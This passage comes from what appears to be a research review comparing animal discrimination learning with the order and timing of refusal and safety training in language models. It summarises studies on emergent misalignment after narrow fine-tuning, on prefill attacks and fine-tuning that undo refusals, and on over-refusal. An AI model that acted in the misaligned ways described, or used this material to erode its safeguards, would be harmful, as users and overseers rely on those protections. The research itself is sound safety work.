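The two orders had similar averages, 79.6% and 77.3%, and Lin and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to order. But each goal scored higher when it was trained last. Helpfulness differed by more than nine percentage points between the two orders, even though the method is designed to limit interference. That difference may matter more than the average to a developer choosing a model. The harmful prompts in this test were plainly harmful, so the results don't show which model would handle borderline requests better.

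Stage order had a larger effect in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), which trained models to decline both harmful requests and questions they couldn't answer. Models that learned safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers. Models trained in the reverse order avoided both losses and still learned to refuse. The two stages used different data and training methods, so the effect may be due more to those methods than to the two kinds of refusal.

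### Cleaner tests on reasoning

Reasoning problems allow better controls because researchers can generate as many as they like, set the difficulty precisely and check the answers. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic word problems and puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, and defined difficulty by the structure of the problem, such as the number of steps in the solution. They trained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on the easier levels and tested them on harder levels not used in training. Every ordering of the training examples had the same number of updates.

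The following results are for word problems that need at least 11 steps, after reinforcement learning on problems with one to five.

| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |

Training helped a lot, but order made almost no difference. Mordig and colleagues found no consistent advantage for any order in SFT either, including orders that went from hard to easy or mixed several levels. The models' answers were about equally long regardless of order, which suggests that the curricula didn't change how they worked through a problem.

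One possible reason is that the models had little to learn from the easy problems. Even the smallest Llama model could solve 95% of the one-step problems before training. In people, easy examples helped most when the learner didn't yet know which feature mattered, and these models had presumably already learned that. Mordig and colleagues mainly compared accuracy at the end of training, so a curriculum might still have made learning faster.

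Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 mathematics problems, sorted from easy to hard or from hard to easy by several measures of difficulty. The best order depended on the model, the measure and the test. When they sorted the problems by number of reasoning steps, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.9% on the school-level problems of GSM8K after hard-to-easy training, 60.4% after easy-to-hard training and 62.5% after random order. On the much harder MATH test, it did best after easy-to-hard training, scoring 21.9%, compared with 20.3% after hard-to-easy training and 18.6% after random order.

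Jia and colleagues attribute such results to the strength of the model and the complexity of the task. Recency could explain some of them more simply. A model trained from hard to easy was trained most recently on easy problems, so it may do better on an easy test than a model that finished with hard ones. Recency can't explain all the results, because Mistral-7B usually did better with hard-to-easy training even on harder tests.

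Chance must also account for some of the variation. Each test had 512 problems, so two equally good models that each solve about 60% could easily differ by up to six percentage points. Jia and colleagues' first set of results alone compares eight sorted orders with random order across three models and five tests, which makes 120 comparisons.

### When should order matter?

*Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (Ding and Ye, 2026) tries to explain why curricula work on some tasks and fail on others. Ding and Ye used SFT to train a small Qwen model on three tasks, with the same amount of data for each order. The mixed order was the curriculum with half of the examples at each stage replaced by random ones.

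| Task | Measure of difficulty | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Number of blank cells | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Arithmetic reasoning | Number of reasoning steps | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Code | How often a GPT model solved it | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Their explanation concerns how much training on one level of difficulty helps with another. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on level i, which gives the direction in which that loss increases fastest. A small training step on level j changes the loss on level i by about −η g_i·g_j, where η is the learning rate. A step on level i itself would change it by −η g_i·g_i. Ding and Ye call the ratio of these two changes relative transfer:

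$$\mathrm{Re}(i,j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{g_i \cdot g_i}$$

Suppose the gradient for easy problems is (2, 0) and the gradient for hard problems is (1, 2). The ratio of their dot product to the easy gradient's squared length is 2/4, so a step on hard problems helps with easy ones half as much as a step on easy problems would. If the hard gradient is (3, 1), the ratio is 1.5, and a step on hard problems helps with easy ones more than a step on easy problems would. If it is (−1, 2), the ratio is −0.5, and training on hard problems makes the model worse at easy ones.

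In the last stage of the curriculum, Ding and Ye measured strong transfer from the hardest level to the easier levels for Sudoku, and much weaker transfer for arithmetic and code. This fits their results. A model trained only on hard Sudokus at the end can still solve easy ones, whereas the other tasks need some easier examples mixed in. When they adjusted the mixture according to the measured transfer, accuracy rose to 23.1%, 42.8% and 61.9%, better than any fixed order. The explanation is still tentative, because they tested only three tasks, each with a different kind of difficulty.

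The easy-to-hard effect in animals concerns transfer in the opposite direction, from easy cases to later hard ones. The measure isn't symmetric. With gradients of (2, 0) and (1, 2), transfer is 0.5 from hard to easy but 0.4 from easy to hard. Ding and Ye's analysis is therefore better evidence about whether a model forgets easy cases than about whether easy cases prepare it for hard ones.

Transfer alone also can't make order matter. If the gradients stayed fixed, a step on easy examples followed by a step on hard ones would leave the model in the same place as the reverse, just as order has no effect in Spence's account when the two gradients are fixed. The difference arises because each step changes the next gradient. For one small step of each kind, the difference between the two final sets of parameters is approximately

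$$w_{\text{easy first}} - w_{\text{hard first}} \approx \eta^2\left(H_{\text{hard}}\,g_{\text{easy}} - H_{\text{easy}}\,g_{\text{hard}}\right)$$

where each H is a matrix that describes how that gradient changes as the model's parameters change. Because η is squared, the effect of swapping two steps is very small. Order can have a large effect only if such differences accumulate over many steps, as they might when a developer trains on long blocks of one kind of example.

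The order of examples in refusal training should depend most on how training on harmful examples affects the model's responses to harmless ones near the boundary. Chen and colleagues' gradient analysis of Llama-2-7B-Chat suggests that it may improve those responses little or even make them worse. If so, a developer should mix the two kinds of example throughout training and avoid ending with a block of refusals.

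### What else changes with the order

The learning rate usually falls during training, which can almost erase the effect of late examples. One common schedule follows half a cosine wave from the highest rate down to zero. The first half of the examples then accounts for about 82% of the total learning rate, and the last tenth for less than 0.2%. If a developer sorts the data from easy to hard under this schedule, the hardest tenth barely affects the model, almost as if it had been removed. Sorting could then beat shuffling for the same reason that selection does. Training with a constant learning rate would test for this. Changing the overall learning rate, as Gao and colleagues did, doesn't, because the late examples still get the smallest share.

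Stopping partway through a sorted list also changes which examples the model sees. Gupta, Shah and Zhang found higher over-refusal after training on the hardest half of their list, but we can't attribute this result to order alone.

In pretraining, sorting text by difficulty can also sort it by subject. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters on the same 300 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by a simple feature such as word frequency or verb variety. Sorting by word frequency put text with rarer words first, which placed much of the computer code early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. The early text was easier for the models to predict, probably because so much of it was code. Any benefit from this order could come from starting with easy text or from starting with code.

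The direction of the ordering did seem to matter in one of the small models, where reversing the verb-based order removed much of the gain in accuracy. But the advantages of the curricula faded as the models grew. Random order gave noisier gradients than the curricula in models of 14 to 70 million parameters, and the differences in training stability had narrowed by 410 million.

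## Should a model meet harmful examples early, late or never?

Pretraining usually exposes a model to a lot of harmful text before refusal training begins. A developer could remove that text, rewrite it, or hold it back until the model has learned other things. Removing it can keep a model from learning dangerous facts, but in several experiments it left models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Whether early or late exposure works better seems to depend on what the developer wants the model to learn.

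### How close is this to errorless learning?

Terrace's pigeons made the fewest errors when the unrewarded stimulus (S−) appeared early and in a weak form. If we treat answering a request as the response, harmful requests are the S−, and a model can first encounter anything like them in pretraining.

Pretraining only loosely matches the pigeon experiments, because a model in pretraining doesn't answer requests and so can't make unrewarded mistakes as a pigeon does. Training on a harmful page makes the model more likely to write such a page, which is closer to feeding the pigeon for pecking at S−. Training on a dialogue in which someone refuses a harmful request only shows the model the correct response, as supervised fine-tuning does.

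The experiments also vary when the harmful material first appears, but they don't increase its strength gradually. They therefore resemble Terrace's comparison of early and late introduction, not his fading procedure.

### Four starting times

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on text rated as safe.

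The safety data came from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). A language model rewrote harmful pages, keeping the facts but explaining what was wrong or dangerous. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the history. The worst pages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and gives its reasons, and some of these dialogues then became articles about ethics. Harmful passages also carried a warning tag, a special token inserted at about 5% of positions. Sam and colleagues trained one set of models with the tags and another without.

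"Never" means only that the model saw no harmful examples in pretraining. All the models later went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, so the "never" models resemble pigeons that first saw S− after weeks of training on S+.

The tags allow a different way of generating text, SafeBeam, which keeps ten candidate continuations. At each step, it calculates how likely the model is to produce the warning tag next after each candidate. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities and continues with the most likely of the remaining continuations. The table shows which starting time gave the fewest harmful answers with SafeBeam and with ordinary sampling.

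| When tested | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on school mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Under attack with an optimized string of characters | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining. That fits Terrace's finding that late introduction works badly, but his account doesn't explain why waiting until 20% or 60% should beat starting immediately. Sam and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a model may need a stable grasp of language before safety data can change it deeply.

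Starting early usually worked best with SafeBeam, which depends on how well the model has learned to link the tag with harmful text. It also helped a simple classifier separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal representations, especially when the training data included tags. But SafeBeam was more robust to the optimized attack after a delayed start, so better separation inside the model didn't guarantee safer behaviour.

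The differences were clearest after the models had trained on mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful but can still weaken refusals. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Mixing post-training data into pretraining barely changed how well models did on that data right after post-training, but models with more early exposure forgot less of it when they later trained on chemistry. A developer who tests a model only at the end of alignment training could miss an effect of timing.

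Sam and colleagues measured over-refusal with ordinary requests from a public instruction dataset. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 0% or 20% complied slightly more often. With SafeBeam, an early start caused somewhat more refusals, but a larger share of the remaining answers were helpful. Few of these requests were probably borderline, so the results can't show whether timing changed the boundary between what the models answered and refused.

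### Timing or amount?

A model that starts safety training earlier also sees more safety data. Training included this data for all 600 billion tokens when it started at 0%, for 480 billion when it started at 20% and for 240 billion when it started at 60%. The 0% model therefore had about two and a half times as much practice with the warning tags as the 60% model, which could explain its advantage with SafeBeam even if timing had no effect.

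Sam and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer. The amount could still matter, though, because the best amount may be somewhere in the middle, and the models that started at 20% and 60% may have been closer to it.

The models' general knowledge scores also suggest that they differed in more than timing. The model that started at 0% scored 12.7% on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 10.0% for a start at 20%, 5.8% for 60% and 6.0% for never. The rewritten pages probably contained facts that the safe-only text lacked.

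A better comparison would give every model the same total amount of safety data, say 24 billion tokens. Spread over all of training, this would be 4% of the text, but if it started 60% of the way through, it would be 10% of the remaining text. The late model would then get a more concentrated dose, so this design would remove the largest difference but couldn't isolate timing completely. Repeating each pretraining run would also help, since the variation Sam and colleagues report for ordinary sampling seems to come from generating several answers with the same model.

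### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

Most of the safety data in those experiments had been rewritten. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added raw toxic text instead. They pretrained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus posts from the online forum 4chan. They varied the posts' share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models on each mixture.

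Raising the share of toxic text made the untreated model more toxic, up to a share of 20%. The researchers then tried several ways to correct the models: a prompt asking for respectful language, steering, SFT and DPO. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The table shows average toxicity on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP), on a scale from 0 to 100.

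| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RTP, clean data | RTP, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The 10% model, which had read toxic text, started out more toxic than the clean model and ended up less toxic under every treatment, although SFT made little difference. Strong steering damaged the 10% model's ability to predict ordinary text more than the clean model's, which weakens what looks like the most impressive result. Medium steering of the 10% model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean one. In that comparison, the 10% model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3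 against 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing because the two models predicted ordinary text almost equally well after DPO.

Li and colleagues explain the benefit by how a model stores concepts. It has fewer internal dimensions than concepts to represent, so the concepts must share. They define the entanglement of concept i as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each v is a direction of length 1 that represents a concept. If the direction for toxicity has a product of 0.8 with the direction for politics, moving the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the direction for politics. If the product is 0.3, the side effect is much smaller. In a tiny artificial model, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced this. In Olmo-1B, classifiers reading the model's internal activity detected toxicity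 about one percentage point more accurately when a quarter of the data was toxic.

This is closer to the experiment in which rats drank sugar solutions before learning which ones preceded illness than to errorless learning. In both, early exposure without correction seems to have made it easier to learn a distinction later. But the rats only tasted the solutions, whereas the model also learned to produce toxic text, so the exposure would have made the released model worse if the developer had not trained it further.

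The best amount of toxic data is also uncertain. Above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less so than the clean model. When the researchers attacked strongly steered models with 200 harmful prompts, the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time on the model trained with 10% toxic data and 46% of the time on the model trained with clean data, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the toxic text was in the mixture from the beginning, the experiment compares some exposure with none and can't show when exposure should start.

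### Withholding knowledge and teaching a distinction

Maini and colleagues also found that removing harmful text could backfire. They pretrained models on different versions of the data, gave them all safety training, and then trained them further on mathematics. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
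| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The above and refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The above and moral education | 20.0% |

Adding warning tags and SafeBeam lowered the rate to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the tags appeared only in instruction tuning. This favours starting early, though pretraining also supplied far more tagged text than instruction tuning did.

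O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted a model without knowledge useful for making biological weapons, so they removed about 8% of pretraining documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. On difficult multiple-choice questions about such biology, a filtered model scored 33.9% and an unfiltered one 43.6%, where guessing would give 25%. Filtering hardly changed general knowledge.

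The filtered models were also hard to teach the missing material. They still did poorly after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining. The main weakness of filtering was that the models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

Filtering worked for one team and backfired for the other because they had different aims. A model can't give the details of a virus that its training data never covered, even if it complies with the request. But it needs no rare facts to write an insult or to begin answering a harmful request, and it can refuse such a request only if it recognizes the harm. O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar distinction between precise knowledge and general tendencies. They found that the filtered model from Maini and colleagues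 was only slightly harder than the unfiltered one to corrupt by fine-tuning, and much easier to mislead with a prompt full of harmful examples.

Discrimination learning concerns only the second aim. Like a pigeon trained only on the rewarded stimulus (S+), a model trained only on harmless requests has learned little that would make it treat a harmful one differently. Filtering out knowledge doesn't change this, but it limits what the model can reveal when it answers.

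Even withholding knowledge is difficult if the model can work it out from what remains. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) invented a small world of drugs and their effects. Statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counted as acceptable, because patients need to know about side effects, while statements that answered how to cause heart failure counted as harmful. A small model trained without any of the harmful statements still learned to reverse the acceptable ones. It answered harmful questions 30.6% of the time when an attacker wrote the first words of its reply, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning.

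Removing every mention of a dangerous effect solved this problem but cut accuracy on safe questions from about 73% to 54%. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings left the attack rates high, at 43.0% and 62.0%. Rewriting keeps the facts in the text, so it is useful for teaching a model history but not for keeping information about a poison from it.

Removing knowledge can make refusal easier to teach. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found this for medical knowledge when the filter removed individual tokens, but not when it removed whole documents. The suggested reason is that the model then only has to tell words it has seen from words it hasn't, which is much simpler than telling toxic uses of familiar words from harmless ones.

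### Larger models

No one appears to have repeated the experiment of Sam and colleagues with a larger model. In the closest follow-up, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and one with 3 billion on 500 billion. They inserted short comments into about a tenth of the documents, which included both harmful and harmless text. In each comment, an assistant judged the preceding passage by a written set of principles. One version of each model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only in the final stage.

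This design largely controls for the amount of training data, since both versions learned from exactly the same tokens. The late version processed the commented documents twice, but the second time it learned only from the comments.

Starting early was better for the model's values. One test gave the model dilemmas with two possible actions, such as reporting fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug or hiding them so that patients could keep taking it. The early version made fewer risky choices than the late one, by about 4 percentage points in the smaller model and 19 in the larger. There was apparently only one run of each, so we can't yet conclude that the advantage grows with scale. The advantage also depended on later training that used the same style of comment.

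The late start was as good or slightly better for resisting attacks that try to extract harmful answers. This matches Sam and colleagues' results for ordinary sampling, in which the earliest start wasn't the safest. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the comments may strengthen refusals. If so, this is the same recency effect that complicates experiments on the order of fine-tuning data.

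In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect of timing in models with 6.9 billion parameters. They added invented articles and stories in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations to the training data, then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action. After post-training, models chose the bad action 13.2% of the time if these documents had appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2% if they had appeared only in the last 1%. The late models were trained on about a tenth as many of these documents, so adding them late seems efficient, at least on this test.

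They also added documents in which AI systems behave badly. Before post-training, this raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51%. After post-training, the model trained on these documents throughout made fewer bad choices than one trained on ordinary data, much as Li and colleagues found with toxic text. But adding the bad examples only near the end could cause harm that survived post-training. A developer who wants a model to learn from bad examples may therefore do better to include them early and follow them with plenty of other training.

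Starting early does not reliably protect a model against later training. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the share of direct harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the models that had started early had no clear advantage. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2% in every model.

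## Where does the comparison with animals fail for neural networks?

Simple neural networks show peak shift when researchers train them on the tasks given to animals, so the effect doesn't depend on anything that only animals have. The comparison is much weaker for training order. Repeating the examples, averaging them in batches or training on something else afterwards can each remove the effects of order. A language model also starts with much relevant knowledge that the pigeons lacked.

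### What simple networks reproduce

In *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998) trained small layered networks on tasks from published animal experiments, then tested them on new stimuli. The networks reproduced ordinary generalization, peak shift and the effects of intensity.

Dawson and Gupta (2017), in *Probability matching in perceptrons*, point out that learning in a perceptron, a network whose inputs connect directly to its output, is formally equivalent to mathematical accounts of classical conditioning. Training the output to turn on corresponds to reward, and training it to turn off to no reward. A network that follows the same equations as a theory of animal learning should fit the same data as the theory and make the same wrong predictions.

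Neural networks probably differ from animals in how peak shift changes over time. In some of Terrace's pigeons, the shift had disappeared after 60 sessions. Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting shifts in generalization gradients with perceptrons*, found that commonly used networks don't predict a shift that appears and then disappears unless their output functions are changed to resemble cells in the brain's cortex, which respond most to one value of a stimulus and less to values on either side. If language models behave like the unmodified networks, a developer can't count on extra training to remove an exaggerated response.

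The same simulations predicted that a shifted peak develops more slowly when the contrast is easier. A model trained with distant harmless prompts might therefore show less exaggeration than one trained with close prompts only because it needs more updates. Researchers testing whether close harmless prompts push the strongest refusal outward should measure the shift at several points in training.

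### Why order can stop mattering

A learner with three features is enough to show where the shift comes from and what happens to order. Let S+ have the first two features, written (1, 1, 0), and let S− have the last two, written (0, 1, 1). The learner's response to a stimulus x is w·x, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. After each example, the weights change by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(\text{target} - w \cdot x)\,x$$

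The target is 1 for S+ and 0 for S−, the learning rate α is 0.5, and all the weights start at zero.

If S+ comes first, the response is 0, which is too low by 1, so the rule raises the first two weights to 0.5. The response to S− is then 0.5 because it shares the middle feature with S+, so the rule lowers the last two weights by 0.25. If S− comes first, the response is already correct, so no weights change. Training on S+ then raises the first two weights to 0.5.

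The last column of the table gives the response to a new stimulus beyond S+, (1.5, 0.5, 0), which has more of the feature unique to S+ and less of the shared feature.

| Training | Weights | Response to S+ | Response to S− | Response beyond S+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S+ only | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| S+ then S−, one pass | (0.5, 0.25, −0.25) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.88 |
| S− then S+, one pass | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
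| Either order, many passes | (2/3, 1/3, −1/3) | 1 | 0 | 1.17 |

After one pass, order matters a great deal. The learner that saw S+ first no longer responds to S− and shows a peak shift, whereas the learner that saw S− first behaves as if it had never seen S−.

Each pass reduces the difference between the two learners to a quarter of its previous size, and after five passes no weight differs by more than 0.001. Both learners still show a peak shift. To keep the response to S− at zero, the rule reduces the weight of the shared feature, and the weight of the feature unique to S+ rises to compensate, from 1/2 under S+ training alone to 2/3. A stimulus with more of that feature therefore gets a stronger response than S+ itself. In this example, the final shift depends on which stimuli the learner saw, not on their order.

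Many sets of three weights would satisfy the two targets, but the rule only adds or subtracts multiples of S+ and S−, so if the weights start at zero, it can reach only one of those sets. A deep network is not guaranteed to have a single reachable solution, because its features change during training. The effect of an example therefore depends on what the network has already learned, and two orders may lead to different solutions that fit the training data equally well. Order can also affect the result when training stops before the differences it causes have disappeared. Fine-tuning often uses only one pass through the data, and developers may stop early to protect a model's other abilities.

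*How training and testing histories affect generalisation* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2010) uses the term path dependence for cases where different histories seem to produce the same behaviour but further tests reveal a difference. For example, two procedures may teach the same discrimination but lead to different responses to other stimuli. A developer who tests a model only on the training prompts, or on prompts much like them, would miss such a difference.

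Evidence from language models is mixed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied narrow fine-tuning that makes a model misbehave widely. They tried different learning schedules to find a solution that fitted the training data equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere, and found no strong example. This suggests that the schedule made little difference to the solution the model reached, although other schedules might have worked.

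Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found that training order leaves a lasting trace inside a model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts about people, one after another, with each person's name replaced by an invented alias such as "prickly cyan mouse". They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell aliases in the first set from those in the last. The probe was right more than 90% of the time on aliases it hadn't been trained on. After the model made 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the probe was still right about 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

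The trace reflected recency in particular. When the researchers retrained the model on an old set, the activity for that set moved to the most recent end of the sequence. More training on a set also moved its activity in that direction. The probes worked just as well when every training example was new, so repetition wasn't necessary.

A trace that a probe can detect does not necessarily affect what the model does, and facts about people are very different from refusals. Still, the result suggests a problem with the direct test proposed earlier. Ending every run with the same shuffled examples would give the models similar recent experience, but the models themselves would still differ.

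Repetition weakens the predictions about starting with clear cases and gradually introducing borderline ones, especially if the developer later makes several passes through the whole dataset. It has much less effect on the predictions about which examples to include.

### Prompts have no wavelength

A language model represents prompts in thousands of dimensions, and training determines which prompts count as similar. Even if researchers find a suitable measure of the distance between prompts, the model's response may not weaken with distance in the way Spence's account requires.

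The earlier worked examples used bell-shaped gradients, which are almost flat at the top. Suppose instead that both gradients fall in straight lines, and that the inhibitory one is 0.6 times as high and as steep. Each step from S+ away from S− loses more excitation than inhibition, so the peak stays at S+. Straight gradients also remove the advantage of easy training, because training on any pair wider than the hard one separates the two hard stimuli by the same amount, as long as the gradients haven't reached zero. Exponential gradients, which are curved but come to a sharp point, don't produce a peak shift either, and they make training on the hard pair the best choice.

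Animals and people usually produce curved generalization gradients. In *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) found roughly straight ones in an image network trained to recognize 15 kinds of animal. They plotted how strongly the network activated the correct category against each picture's distance from the category's centre.

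This is weak evidence of a real difference. When the researchers measured distance from the average of each category, the points split into a rising branch and a falling one. They got a single declining line only by searching for a centre that would produce one. They also took both the distances and the activations from the same output layer, which makes a straight line more likely.

*Generalization Gradients in Deep Vision Models* (Carstensen, Frankland and Favila, 2025) compared distances between images inside a range of vision models with people's judgments of how similar the images were. For most sets of images, the relationship was curved as it is in people, regardless of the model. But the models placed many pairs too far apart. The study also used people's judgments to measure response, so it is stronger evidence that the models' distances resemble human ones than of how the models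 themselves generalize.

Straight gradients don't rule out a stronger response beyond S+ if the learner compares features directly, as the three-feature learner does. In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist represent a stimulus by the activity it causes in the sense organs. They predict the response from its overlap with S+ minus its overlap with S−:

$$d(s) = s \cdot s^+ - s \cdot s^-$$

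Along a straight line from S− through S+ and beyond, this quantity keeps rising. Intensity is the clearest case, because a louder noise or a brighter light activates the same receptors more strongly. In one cited experiment, rats learned to respond to only one of two noises, at 78 and 87 decibels. Responding rose from the unrewarded noise towards the rewarded one whichever was louder, so the rats weren't just responding more to louder sounds. A change of colour, by contrast, moves the activity to different receptors, and the response eventually falls.

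Whether refusal has a peak therefore depends on how a model represents increasing harm. Refusal should keep getting firmer if more harmful requests have more of the same features, but it may weaken if they bring in new ones. In the earlier series about tracking phones, the most extreme requests could bring in new features because they mention a refuge and an intention to hurt someone, which the training requests don't. The animal experiments don't show which will happen, so any prediction about where refusal will be strongest is weaker.

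### How far narrow training spreads

A generalization gradient would be useless if training on one topic changed a model's behaviour equally on every topic. Emergent misalignment looked like such a case, because GPT-4o gave dangerous answers to unrelated questions after Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it to write insecure code.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the spread of harmful behaviour does depend on distance from the training data. They fine-tuned models from several families on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about sport, and tested them on 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how far the model's internal activity for each prompt lay from the average for the training data. Prompts closer to that average drew more harmful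 answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmful answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

These figures probably make the gradient look tidier than it is, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer for each model, although the pattern appeared in many layers. For the three advice datasets, prompts that allowed more open-ended answers also tended to lie closer to the training data. This could explain part of the gradient for those datasets, but it can't explain the one for insecure code.

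How similar two examples are inside a model doesn't always match how similar they seem to a person. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as either advice or code, the code caused about half as much misalignment on ordinary questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment varied more with the task than with the subject. A model trained on bad tutoring misbehaved more on tutoring prompts, across subjects, than one trained on bad critiques.

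The prediction that close harmless prompts sharpen the boundary depends on how close the prompts are in the model's representations. A developer might match a harmful instruction with a harmless question on the same topic and consider the pair close, while the model represents the two quite differently. The pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues print match instructions with questions in this way. Matching both topic and type of request would be safer.

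Small changes in wording can also greatly change how harmful a model's answers are. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, which left its meaning largely unchanged. The average harmfulness of the answers varied by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the tokens added. Distance from the training data hardly predicted these changes or those caused by paraphrasing. A direction in the model's internal space predicted them better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but the researchers had to fit that direction to the fine-tuned model's behaviour. A test of refusal should therefore use several wordings of every request, because a single wording could create a false peak or hide a real one.

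Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that a model trained only on harmless prompts to answer instead of refusing can also start answering harmful ones, unless a surface feature of the training prompts can account for the change.

How far a behaviour spreads also depends on how long training lasts. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned with both seeds. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In five of those runs, stopping at that checkpoint avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance.

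A small change could have started before it was detectable, because a checkpoint counted as safe if its difference from a model trained on secure code wasn't statistically significant. Even so, the timing differs from that in some of Terrace's pigeons, which lost the peak shift with longer training. Training on harmful prompts alone should still make refusal spread, but a developer can't predict how soon from the animal experiments.

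### Starting with knowledge and rules

Terrace could choose when a pigeon first saw the green key, but a language model has normally read about both harmful and harmless subjects before refusal training begins. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This was true even of activity recorded in the pretrained model, before any instruction training.

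In the three-feature learner, the starting weights can matter even when training order doesn't. If they are (0.3, −0.3, 0.3) instead of zeros, the learner still gives no response to S+ or S− before training and responds correctly to both after many passes. But its weights end at about (0.97, 0.03, −0.03), and its response to the stimulus beyond S+ is 1.47 instead of 1.17. Two language models could likewise behave the same on every training prompt, before and after training, and still differ on more extreme prompts.

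The knowledge a model has before fine-tuning weakens the case for starting with clear examples. It also makes introducing harmless or harmful prompts early in fine-tuning less like Terrace's procedure.

A language model can also use a rule that someone states in words, which a pigeon can't. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments on how people classify stimuli outside the range they trained on, such as lines much shorter and steeper than any in training. People extended a rule to the new stimuli when they could easily put it into words. When the task depended on a less conscious kind of learning, they didn't, and later studies found that macaques and pigeons didn't either.

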